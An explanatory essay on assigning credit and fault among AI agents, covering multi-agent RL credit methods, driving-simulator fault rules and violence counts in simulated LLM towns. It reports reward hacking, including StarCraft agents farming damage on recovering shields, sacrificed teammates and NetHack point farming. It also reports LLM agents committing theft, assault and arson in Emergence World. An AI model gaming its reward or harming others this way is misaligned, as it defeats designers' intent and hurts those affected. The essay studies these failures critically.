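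C3 was tested on mathematics problems with a two-agent team. To check its credits, its ranking of alternative messages was compared with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. C3, using four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation this comparison could give. After training with C3, the team solved 82.8% of problems in MATH500, a standard test, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with a shared score and 69.3% for teams trained with a critic.

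C3 becomes much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message in a chain, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first message in the ten-agent chain made little difference to the final answer. By their formula, each half would need about 100 continuations instead of two to bring the correlation back to around 0.6. In a simulated society, where an insult might lead to a killing hundreds of messages later, estimating how much the insult contributed could take an enormous amount of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, also warns that C3 needs more computation as the record gets longer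 and the number of messages grows.

Removing a whole agent takes less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, so it can't earn credit just because its partner is capable. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's result and its own.

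The gains were small and uneven. Compared with a shared reward, this method raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for the four models in the main comparison, but one of those models fell from 57.5% to 45% on another set of problems. The method also used more computation. Chen and colleagues add that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. The result therefore measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of the particular message it wrote.

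*COSAC* avoids replays by fitting a formula in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's score. This can go wrong when an action's effect depends on what another agent did. In the running example, the victim dies only if A and B both strike. If each strikes half the time, the best additive formula assigns half a death to every strike by A or B, and nothing to C's. That is correct for A on average, because A strikes before B acts. But B's strike kills the victim only if A has already struck, and the formula assigns it half a death either way. Adding terms for pairs of actions would fix this example, and *COSAC* tests such terms, but someone has to decide which combinations to include.

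Counterfactual credit can also improve a team without retraining its models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a method that replays a team's policy with and without a query for information, accounts for the query's cost, and uses the result to choose better prompts. Agents could not injure one another in any of these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the methods would assign credit for harm.

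### Agents that farm damage

The best-documented exploit of a damage reward comes from StarCraft, a war game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a benchmark in which a separate agent controls each soldier on a team. By default, the team is rewarded for damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for winning. Designers can instead choose a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives agents much less feedback.

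Some enemies have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, that agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for their shields to recover, and then damage them again. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this happening during training, in fights between three soldiers with ranged weapons and five that had to come close to attack. After brief training, the three won almost every fight. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, so a designer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

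Dharna and colleagues report a similar problem in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the entrance and killed monsters for points instead of trying to complete the game.

One precaution is to make winning worth more than fighting. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) awards up to 1 point for damage, up to 4 for kills and 8 for winning a StarCraft battle. This wouldn't be enough if enemies could recover and every new wound counted, because agents could keep wounding the same enemies for points and win later. However, the paper calculates damage from the change in the enemy's total health since the last step. If a recovery counts as negative damage, agents gain nothing by letting enemies recover and wounding them again.

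A damage reward can also leave out harm to teammates. In another StarCraft battle in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, six soldiers faced 24 weaker enemies. One or two learned to lure most of the enemies away and die, while the rest hid and later attacked from behind. This won the battle, so it was a success by the designers' standards. The default reward, as the benchmark describes it, has no penalty for losing a teammate, so the agents had no incentive to find a way to win without the sacrifice. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) used a reward that subtracts the health the agents' side loses and another 10 points for each of their units that dies.

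These rewards are still used. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on the same benchmark with a reward of 10 points for each enemy death. One version also includes a term for enemy health.

### Wounding in order to heal

In StarCraft, the agents had to wait for the enemy's shields to recover. If a designer also rewards healing, an agent can both damage a victim and heal it. Suppose a medic receives a reward of 1 for each point of health it restores and a penalty of 0.5 for each point of damage it causes. If it deals 20 points of damage to a healthy victim and then heals it fully, it loses 10 and gains 20, for a net reward of 10. After 50 repetitions, the medic has a net reward of 500, and the victim ends the episode with full health.

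Raising the penalty for damage to 1 per point removes this gain, but only if the log records the medic as the instigator. The medic could instead lure the victim into a campfire that someone else had lit. The log would record whoever lit the fire as the instigator, and the medic would get a reward of 20 for treating the burns.

Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, solves both problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the agent gets its ordinary reward plus

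F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Let the potential be the victim's health, and let this replace the separate payments for damage and healing. If γ = 1, the wound costs 20 and the treatment earns 20, whoever or whatever caused the wound. The next table gives the result for γ = 0.99.

| Step | Wound, then heal | Leave the victim alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 × 80 − 100 = −20.80 | 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1.00 |
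| Second, discounted | 0.99 × (0.99 × 100 − 80) = 18.81 | 0.99 × (0.99 × 100 − 100) = −0.99 |
| Total | −1.99 | −1.99 |

The medic does no better by wounding the victim than by leaving it alone. The same is true of any longer cycle. When we add up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

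γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Only the victim's health at the start and the end affects the total.

### Why shaping can't teach an agent to care

For an episode that ends, the standard method sets the final potential to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping is safe because adding the same constant to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. For the same reason, shaping can't give an agent a concern for others that its underlying reward lacks.

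Suppose A gets 5 for taking the victim's food, can take it only by killing the victim, and gets no other reward apart from shaping. The victim starts with 100 health points, and γ = 1. If A kills the victim, A loses 100 in shaping rewards as the victim's health falls, and ends with 5 − 100 = −95. If A leaves the victim alone, A gets no food and still loses 100 when the episode ends and the potential drops to zero, so it ends with −100. Killing is still better by 5, as it was without shaping.

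Shaping can still help if the underlying reward penalizes the death. A then gets feedback at each blow instead of working out at the end which of its actions mattered, so it may learn much sooner to spare the victim.

If A's reward doesn't depend on a victim's health, the designer has to change the underlying reward to make A take that health into account. One way is to leave the final potential at the victim's final health. Killing the victim then gives A a total of −95 and leaving it alone gives 0, so A leaves it alone. Wounding the victim and then healing it still gains A nothing. But this is no longer just a training aid, because the designer has decided that one point of a victim's final health is worth a fifth of the food. This reward also doesn't penalize injuries that heal before the episode ends, so a designer who cares about pain needs to penalize the time a victim spends wounded.

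### Other behaviour these rewards encourage

In the documented cases above, agents farm points or sacrifice teammates. The problems below are mostly predicted from how the rewards work, rather than observed in training runs.

Rewarding only the final blow can encourage kill stealing. Suppose an enemy has 100 health, two learners each strike for 60 damage, and whoever lands the final blow gets a reward of 10. If every strike carries a penalty of 1 for the risk involved, the first learner to strike ends with −1 and the second with 9. Each has a reason to wait for the other, and the enemy may go unharmed. Sharing the reward across the team, as the StarCraft benchmark does, removes this incentive. So does a difference reward, which gives each learner the full 10 because both strikes are needed.

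An agent that is penalized only for damage recorded under its own name can benefit by getting a hazard or another agent to cause the damage. A simulated car rewarded for crashes that are another driver's fault has a similar incentive. A difference reward, which compares what happened with a replay that leaves out the agent's action, removes this incentive only if the other agents can react in the replay. Suppose commander D orders B to strike, the strike kills one victim, and B would not have struck without the order. If the replay keeps B's strike fixed, the victim still dies and D's reward is 0. If the replay lets B react, the victim survives and D's reward is −1.

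The closest documented case comes from PAIRED, a training method that Dharna and colleagues describe. One agent sets the difficulty of a task for two others. That agent and one of the two, its partner, get a higher reward when the gap between the two scores widens. In a robotics version, the first agent appeared to tell the other two apart. It made the task easier for its partner and applied stronger forces to the other. The partner gained from its rival's trouble without doing anything to the rival. The researchers never fully worked out how the first agent could tell which was which.

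*Avoiding all contact.* In the earlier example, an agent pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian loses 20 points in the fall. At 0.5 per point, an event-based reward subtracts 10 for the push, but would have subtracted nothing if the agent had let the car hit the pedestrian. An agent with this reward should learn to avoid touching anyone. A difference reward based on the pedestrian's health would give it 80 for the push. Designers can also directly penalise an agent for keeping away. The 2018 StarCraft work subtracts 0.5 from a unit's reward for moving in a direction where there are no other units, which discourages it from wandering away from the fight.

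*Blaming the nearest rescuer.* Suppose a victim will die without help, and the rule subtracts 10 from the reward of whichever medic is nearest when the victim dies. A medic that goes to help has a 60% chance of saving the victim, so it expects to lose 4. If it moves away until a colleague is nearer, it expects to lose nothing, so the rule teaches medics to keep their distance. Penalizing every medic for the death would give them all a reason to stay close. If a life is worth 10, a difference reward gives a medic an expected 6 for going to help when nobody else would.

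### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

In the methods above, the designer builds the attribution into a training signal. The agents that Mu and Najib study instead take their own responsibility into account when they plan. For a bad outcome φ and a set of strategies σ, agent i's utility is

uᵢ(σ) = expected payoff − λ · Dᵢ(σ, φ),

where Dᵢ is the agent's degree of responsibility and λ sets how much it counts.

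To calculate Dᵢ, Mu and Najib first find the probability of the outcome if the members of a group keep to their strategies while everyone else does their best to prevent it. They then apply the Shapley value to these probabilities. In their example of two cars approaching a junction in snow, suppose neither car brakes. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither tries to brake, 0.6 if only the second tries, 0.2 if only the first tries, and 0.12 if both try. The first car's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The first car's is higher because its brakes are more likely to work.

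Mu and Najib predict the agents' behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can increase its own utility by changing only its own strategy. For an example with simpler payoffs than theirs, suppose each car gains 1 unit of utility from the time it saves by not braking, and loses none from a crash itself.

| Weight on responsibility, λ | Which cars brake | Probability of a crash |
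|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Neither | 1 |
| About 1.6 to 12.5 | The first | 0.2 |
| Above 12.5 | Both | 0.12 |

Once the first car brakes, the second adds only 0.08 to the probability of a crash by not braking, so its responsibility is 0.08. It therefore keeps driving unless λ is very high. Agents that care moderately about responsibility may leave all the caution to whichever one can best prevent the harm.

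With λ = 10, Mu and Najib's worked example has an equilibrium in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. But the example's formulas for responsibility don't match the paper's definition. When neither car brakes, the formulas give both cars a responsibility of zero, while the definition gives 0.64 and 0.24. The example still shows how to solve for an equilibrium, but its numbers are weak evidence of how agents would behave under the measure as defined.

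Because the measure depends on what an agent could have prevented, it also creates an incentive to become less capable. If the first car's brakes didn't work at all, its responsibility for the crash would fall from 0.64 to zero, and the second car's would rise from 0.24 to 0.4. An owner who wanted to avoid responsibility could stop maintaining the brakes. To prevent this, the model would have to start early enough to include the decision to neglect the brakes.

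The method also needs a complete, finite model with known probabilities, and it assumes that agents choose actions based only on the current state. Mu and Najib prove that the computer memory needed to find an equilibrium grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the running time may still grow exponentially. They report no experiments and leave learning agents to future work. The method would not cover the hunter-gatherers in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, because they are language models with unknown action probabilities and they remember who attacked them.

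## How do driving simulators decide who was at fault?

Mu and Najib's method would take too much computation to be practical in a simulator that tests driving software on thousands of journeys, so driving simulators usually apply a fixed rule instead. When the vehicle under test touches something, the rule uses the positions and speeds of the two parties to determine whether the contact counts as an at-fault collision.

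Driving simulators need a rule for assigning fault because the test vehicle isn't responsible for every crash it is in. The other vehicles often replay real drivers' recorded trips, so they can't react to what the test vehicle does. If the test vehicle drives more slowly than the car that made the recording, a replayed car may hit it from behind.

### Fault at the moment of contact

nuPlan is a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its rule. The test vehicle is at fault if it hits something that has stopped, something in front of it, or something in an adjacent lane while it is changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. Each simulated journey then gets one of three values:

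- 1 if there was no at-fault collision
- 0.5 if there was one, with a single object such as a traffic cone or barrier
- 0 if there was one with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or more than one with objects.

This value multiplies the rest of the score, along with similar values for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making progress:

score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures).

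The other measures are keeping enough time to avoid a collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A journey that is perfect except for comfort scores 14/16, or 0.875. If the vehicle also clips a cone, the score falls to about 0.44. If it hits a cyclist instead, the score falls to zero. Knocking over two cones also gives zero, so these scores would be a poor measure of harm.

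A vehicle that never moves can never be at fault, so nuPlan gives a zero to any journey with too little progress. This removes the most obvious way to exploit the rule. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still reward cautious driving, and that a planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed) may score better this way than by driving as people do.

BehaviorBench, a more recent benchmark, follows nuPlan but specifies the geometry. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) sorts collisions as follows.

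| Situation at contact | Is the test vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The test vehicle is stationary | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing | Yes |
| The other vehicle is behind | Only during a lane change |
| Any other contact, such as side against side | Only during a lane change |
| The other party is a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

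"Stationary" means slower than 0.1 metres per second, "ahead" means within a 60° cone in front of the test vehicle, and "behind" means within a 30° sector at the rear. The gap counts as closing if it shrinks faster than 0.5 metres per second. A lane change requires the vehicle to overlap at least two lanes and drift sideways by more than 0.3 metres. The drift requirement prevents the program from mistaking a bend or a narrow road for a lane change.

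Two of these rows differ from nuPlan's published rule. nuPlan exempts collisions in which the test vehicle is hit from behind, but BehaviorBench counts them if the test vehicle was changing lanes, which seems right for a driver who swerves in front of someone. BehaviorBench also holds the test vehicle at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. Taken literally, that includes a cyclist who rides into a parked car. This can happen in the simulator because its pedestrians and cyclists replay recordings and will not go around a vehicle that wasn't there in the recording.

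The rule for vehicles ahead can also assign fault to the wrong vehicle. Suppose an oncoming car crosses into the test vehicle's lane. The test vehicle brakes from 50 mph to walking pace, and the other car hits it head-on. Under the rule, the test vehicle is at fault because the oncoming car was ahead and the gap was closing. It would not have been at fault if it had stopped completely a moment before the collision.

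### The same driver with different company

An at-fault rate depends on the other drivers as well as the one being tested. Distelzweig and colleagues trained planners by self-play, in which copies of one policy control every vehicle and learn together. One of these planners had almost no at-fault collisions when it drove among copies of itself. Its rate was about ten times as high among vehicles that followed a simple rule-based model of traffic, because it had learned to rely on how its copies drive. This higher rate showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps of training.

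More caution didn't always reduce collisions. The researchers trained a single policy that could drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The aggressive version collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can create danger. A rule that assigns fault based only on the moment of contact would miss the hesitant driver's part in such a crash if the hesitation led someone else to make the last mistake.

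Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a simpler rule, under which the test vehicle is at fault if the other party is in front of it at impact and the test vehicle is moving towards that party. The rule does not treat lane changes differently, so a driver who cuts in and gets hit from behind is never at fault.

They used this rule to test whether adding a little human driving data to self-play would make the resulting policy safer around people. During training, they penalized the policy for straying too far from a model that imitated human drivers. They then placed each policy among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenarios. The policy trained without human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for the policy trained with three hours of it.

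The rate for *all* collisions fell less, from 2.7% to 1.6%. By subtraction, the rate of collisions that weren't the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. The margins of error are too wide to be sure this increase is real, but it is plausible. The policies trained with human data took longer to finish their journeys and kept more distance, so replayed cars, which cannot brake, had more chances to run into them. Reporting both rates is useful because the at-fault rate alone would hide such a change.

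### How hard was the crash?

Cornelisse and colleagues also measure severity, which neither of the other two rules does. They use the change in the test vehicle's velocity at impact, a common predictor of injuries to the people inside. If mᵢ is the mass of the test vehicle and mⱼ the mass of whatever it hits, the change is

Δvᵢ = [mⱼ / (mᵢ + mⱼ)] · (1 + e) · (closing speed),

where e is 0.1 and represents how much the two bounce apart. If two 1,500 kg cars meet at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each changes velocity by 5.5 m/s.

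With human data, the share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that threshold. The largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 to 7.36 m/s. The paper also reports that the mean fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, but 2.10 must be a mistake. Without human data, 61.6% of at-fault collisions exceeded 5 mph and 94.2% exceeded 1 mph. Even if every collision were only just above the highest of the three thresholds it passed, the mean would be about 2.56 m/s. The mean therefore probably improved by more than the paper reports.

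This measure is about the test vehicle's occupants, so it is a bad guide to the harm done to a pedestrian. If the same car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car's velocity changes by only about 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrian's changes by about 10.5 m/s. A table of crash severity for the test vehicle would rank this crash among the mildest. Anyone assigning harm should calculate the change for both parties and record which one belongs to the victim.

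### A car that cuts in and brakes

Suppose the test vehicle and another car, P, are travelling in adjacent lanes at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. P cuts in 5 metres ahead of the test vehicle and immediately brakes at 7 m/s². The test vehicle runs into the back of P.

The test vehicle is at fault under all three rules because P was ahead and the test vehicle was moving towards it. But a careful driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react and can then brake at 6 m/s² would also have hit P. By the time this driver starts to brake, P is 5.25 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk to about 3 metres. P is also braking harder, so the gap keeps closing and the cars collide about half a second later at a closing speed of 5.8 m/s. To avoid hitting P, the driver would have needed an initial gap of about 20 metres, or more if the brakes took time to reach full force.

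On the 200 most interactive of their 10,000 scenarios, Cornelisse and colleagues found that the at-fault rate of their better policies rose to between 2% and 3%. They argue that some of these collisions weren't failures of the policy, because replayed cars cut in so abruptly that avoiding them was almost physically impossible. They consider how to design a fair benchmark an open question.

Suppose instead that the test vehicle cuts in, completes the lane change, and then brakes hard for no reason, and the car behind hits it. The test vehicle is not at fault under any of the three rules, because the contact came from behind and the lane change was over. The rules are based on the geometry at the moment of impact, so they don't account for how the vehicles got there.

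### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

An alternative is to replay the crash with a competent reference driver in place of the software, and hold the software at fault only if the reference driver avoids the crash. This counterfactual replay changes a whole way of driving instead of a single action. In 2020, Daisuke Nishiyama and colleagues searched for collisions among varied simulated drivers, then separated the avoidable ones, which pointed to defects in the planner, from those that no planner could be expected to prevent.

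Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, base their standard on a United Nations regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation compares such a system with a "careful and competent" human driver. Let τ be the path and speed of the other vehicle. A crash is attributable to the software if

C(software, τ) = 1 and C(reference, τ) = 0,

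where C is 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. The other vehicle does exactly the same thing in both runs.

Their main reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes according to two numbers between 0 and 1. One, the proactive risk, measures whether the vehicle could still stop if the car ahead braked hard. The other, the critical risk, measures how close a collision is at current speeds and accelerations. The braking, in m/s², is

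- 4 × (proactive risk), if the critical risk is 0
- 4 + 2 × (critical risk), otherwise.

With a critical risk of 0.5, for example, the driver brakes at 5 m/s². The maximum is 6 m/s², the braking rate used for the careful driver behind P. That driver could not avoid the crash, so this test clears the software, but the geometric rules did not.

The replay also has limits, because the reference driver follows the path the software chose and can only slow down relative to the software's recorded speed. If the software was speeding, the reference driver starts out speeding too. If the software braked for no reason and a car hit it from behind, the replay cannot undo the braking, so the crash counts as unavoidable. The geometric rules also got this case wrong. To catch it, the replay would have to start before the mistake and let the reference driver choose its own speed.

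Xiao and colleagues prove that the share of crashes their reference driver avoids is a lower bound on the share that *some* driver could have avoided. This is true almost by definition, since the reference driver is one of the possible drivers. The bound is of limited use for judging fault, because a driver with perfect foresight could avoid nearly any crash, and we don't usually blame people for lacking perfect foresight. To judge fault, we need to know whether the reference driver sets a reasonable standard.

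### How much the verdict depends on the reference

To test this, Xiao and colleagues repeated the replays with two other reference drivers. One is a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver, and the other keeps to a set of formal safety distances called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They generated crashes in three kinds of traffic by training a vehicle to collide with the one under test. The table shows the percentage of crashes each reference driver would have avoided.

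| Reference driver | City streets | Chinese highways | German roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reference | 88.7% | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% | 63.8% | 52.0% |
| Formal safety distances | 97.1% | 80.9% | 70.7% |

Of the 408 crashes on city streets, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% and none would have avoided 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24%, or about 98 crashes, count as avoidable depends on which driver we choose. Xiao and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting these disagreements instead of hiding them in a single failure rate.

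The lower figures for roundabouts don't show that the software drove better there. All three reference drivers only brake, but many conflicts at a roundabout come from the side, where steering may be the better response. A driver who could steer might easily have avoided some of the crashes that count as unavoidable. The method also covers only vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists would need their own standards.

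These percentages are shares of crashes, not of journeys, so a planner that crashed once in a million journeys could have an attributable share of 100% if that crash was avoidable.

### Rewarding crashes that are the other driver's fault

The vehicle that caused these crashes was an adversary, trained to cause problems for the software under test. Training an adversary only to collide is a poor way to find defects, because it can succeed by ramming the test vehicle in ways nobody could avoid. Xiao and colleagues found that their main reference driver would have avoided only 7.3% of crashes from an earlier generator called STRIVE and 44.8% of those from another, SafeSim, though the SafeSim figure is based on only about 29 crashes.

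One method starts with a model that has learned to produce realistic driving. At every step, the program scores how much of a threat each surrounding vehicle poses, and it makes the adversary whichever vehicle has scored highest for several steps in a row. Reinforcement learning then adjusts how that vehicle drives.

Xiao and colleagues say this training targets crashes attributable to the software, but their published reward has no term for fault. The adversary gains points for approaching the test vehicle, closing in from the side and hitting it, and loses points for taking too long. The replays with a reference driver take place afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes must therefore have come from something else, most likely the realistic driving that the model learned first. One of their experiments supports this. When they replaced the part of the model that can represent several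 possible manoeuvres with one that represents only a single typical manoeuvre, the share of attributable crashes fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and the share of time steps with physically implausible motion rose from 0.04% to 27.4%.

A designer could include fault in the reward by giving the adversary a reward of 1 for a crash attributable to the software being tested and 0 for any other outcome. The adversary would then get no reward for ramming and would have to look for the situations testers want to find, which are those that a careful driver could handle but the software couldn't.

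But such a reward would change the meaning of fault. Suppose the adversary learns to drift into the test vehicle's lane slowly enough that a careful driver would brake in time. If the test vehicle's software doesn't brake, it is at fault for the crash, even though the adversary was trying to hit it. Between two people, we would blame the one who caused the crash on purpose. The verdict makes sense only as a report of a defect in the software, and it would be a mistake to count the crash as harm the software caused.

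An adversary rewarded for fault would also learn to exploit flaws in the replay. One flaw is that the adversary follows its recorded path even if the reference driver has slowed down and is no longer where the adversary was aiming. If the adversary could react, it might adjust and hit the reference driver too, like the assassin who poisons whichever drink the bodyguard has left unprotected. The replay would therefore treat a near miss as proof that the crash was avoidable, even though the reference driver may have escaped only because the adversary could not react. One safeguard would be to run the reference driver against the live adversary as well, and to report any crash that the driver avoids only in the replay.

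### Who took away the safe moves?

The methods described so far assess only the vehicle under test. When the test vehicle ran into P, the replay showed that the software was not at fault but assigned no responsibility to P. Feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), which Ashwin George and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much one agent restricts another agent's available actions.

Let n₀ be the number of safe moves that agent j would have if agent i made its default move, and let n₁ be the number j has given what i actually does. All the other agents do the same in both cases. The responsibility of i towards j is the share of j's safe moves that i removed:

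FeAR = (n₀ − n₁) / n₀.

Suppose the test vehicle can brake hard, brake gently, keep its speed, accelerate or move into the lane on its left. If P stays in its own lane on the right, all five moves are safe. If P cuts in at a moderate distance, only braking hard and moving left are safe. P has removed three of the five safe moves, so its FeAR is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If P cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes while another car blocks the left lane, the test vehicle has no safe moves. The other car had already made moving left unsafe, so P has removed all four of the remaining safe moves, and its FeAR is 1.

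An agent's FeAR is negative when it gives another agent more room. If P pulls over and the test vehicle's safe moves increase from four to five, P's FeAR is −0.25. If the other agent would have had no safe moves anyway, the fraction is undefined and the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

FeAR also covers near misses, because P's value is 0.6 whether or not the test vehicle brakes in time.

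Norms such as right of way enter the calculation through the *default move*, which George and colleagues call the *Move de Rigueur*, the move that custom requires. Suppose P pulls out of a side road and leaves the test vehicle with two safe moves instead of five. If drivers on the side road must give way, P's default is to wait, and its FeAR is 0.6. If P has priority, its default is to pull out, and its FeAR is zero for the same movement. The designer has to choose the default, as with the baseline for harm.

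Real vehicles don't choose from five moves, so in 2025 George and colleagues extended FeAR to continuous motion. The extended version measures the size of the range of safe actions instead of counting them. Suppose the test vehicle can choose any acceleration from −6 to +2 m/s², a range of 8, and all of these are safe if P stays in its lane. If P cuts in and only accelerations from −6 to −4 remain safe, the safe range shrinks to 2, and FeAR is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. This value depends on how far ahead the program checks for collisions, because an acceleration that is safe for one second may not be safe for five.

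Researchers extended the measure to groups in 2026 because individual values can miss responsibility that agents share. In another example of overdetermination, suppose cars G and H both move into the lane on the test vehicle's left, and either one would be enough to make that lane unsafe. The test vehicle has four safe moves left out of five. If only G had kept to its default, H would still have blocked the lane, so G's FeAR is (4 − 4)/4 = 0. H's FeAR is 0 for the same reason. If both had kept to their defaults, all five moves would have been safe, so the pair's FeAR is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2.

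FeAR counts every safe move equally, so losing a gentle, ordinary move counts the same as losing a desperate one. It also doesn't measure how well the restricted agent used the moves it had left. After P's moderate cut-in, the test vehicle could still have braked hard. If it kept its speed and crashed, the software would be at fault under the reference-driver test, because a careful driver would have avoided the crash. P's FeAR would still be 0.6. An investigator should report both results, since P created the danger and the software failed to respond to it.

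## What do counts of violence in simulated societies show about conduct?

Studies of simulated societies often count every violent act, whoever started it, and compare the totals for different AI models, whereas driving benchmarks leave out crashes that weren't the test vehicle's fault. In May 2026, several news outlets reported such totals from Emergence World, a simulated town built by the startup Emergence AI. Ten agents running on one model committed 683 crimes in 15 days, while ten running on another committed none.

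### Five towns with the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents who had the same jobs and starting resources. Four of the copies each used a different language model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to be at home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also steal, and one theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits.

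The crime count covers successful punches, thefts and arsons but not failed attempts, which VirtualCrime's measure of excessive violence includes. The platform logs every action, and the commands for punching and stealing specify a target, so the log can show both attacker and victim. The arson command has no target, so identifying the people harmed by a fire requires working out who lived in the building or needed it.

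The town forbids all three acts, but the agents' instructions are mixed. Agents have to keep up their "influence", and the prompt lists punching as one way to do so, just before stating that physical violence is criminal. One agent's job description recommends physical confrontations, and another's tells it to take what it can. All the models got these instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why the worlds differed. But they make it hard to infer from any one total what a model would do unprompted.

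The totals below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. The last two columns are estimates that adjust for how long the agents lived. An agent-day is one agent alive for one day.

| World | Crimes | Alive at the end | Agent-days | Crimes per agent-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 150 | 4.6 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 45 to 150 | 2.3 to 7.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | About 40 | About 4.6 |
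| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | At most 70 | At least 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 150 | 0 |

The paper agrees with the announcement on the survivors, Claude's count of zero and GPT-5-mini's very low count. It charts the Gemini and Grok totals but doesn't state them in the text. The two sources differ on the mixed world, where the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. The breakdown also lists 55 arsons in that world, 28 of them by an agent called Flora, but elsewhere the paper says Flora alone committed 56.

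Akkil and colleagues also had a language model check every logged action for violations, and it flagged 600 in the mixed world and 1,018 in the Gemini world. Those figures include failed attempts, suspected lies and entries where an agent only mentioned a crime.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. According to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), the company helps small businesses build AI applications, and it ends its announcement by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. That interest is a good reason to check the numbers against the logs, which the company says it has released.

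### What a total hides

Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's, but the Gemini agents lived almost four times as long, so the two worlds were about equally violent per agent-day. The Grok rate is rough, because early deaths would raise it and a fifth day would lower it to about 3.7. The paper's own rates per action are also close, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

We don't know how much these figures would vary between runs of the same world. The researchers ran each world several times and report that the general pattern held but the numbers changed. They published figures from one run of each world and make no statistical claims about which model is better. Thousands of logged actions don't make up for having figures from only one run, because ten agents that keep reacting to one another are closer to one observation than to ten.

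A total also doesn't show how crime is distributed among the agents. In the mixed world, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown, and the third committed three. Flora and Mira had similar totals (114 and 102), but crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 3.1% of Mira's. Horizon, which ran on GPT-5-mini, committed only four crimes, but they made up 2.0% of its actions because it took only about 200.

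Agents in Emergence World die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so a punch cannot kill. In the hunter-gatherer simulation from *Why Are We Moral?*, by contrast, attacks remove health points. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that the Grok agents died because they spent all their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. This may be true, but the crime count is poor evidence for it, because the Gemini agents were about as violent and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died.

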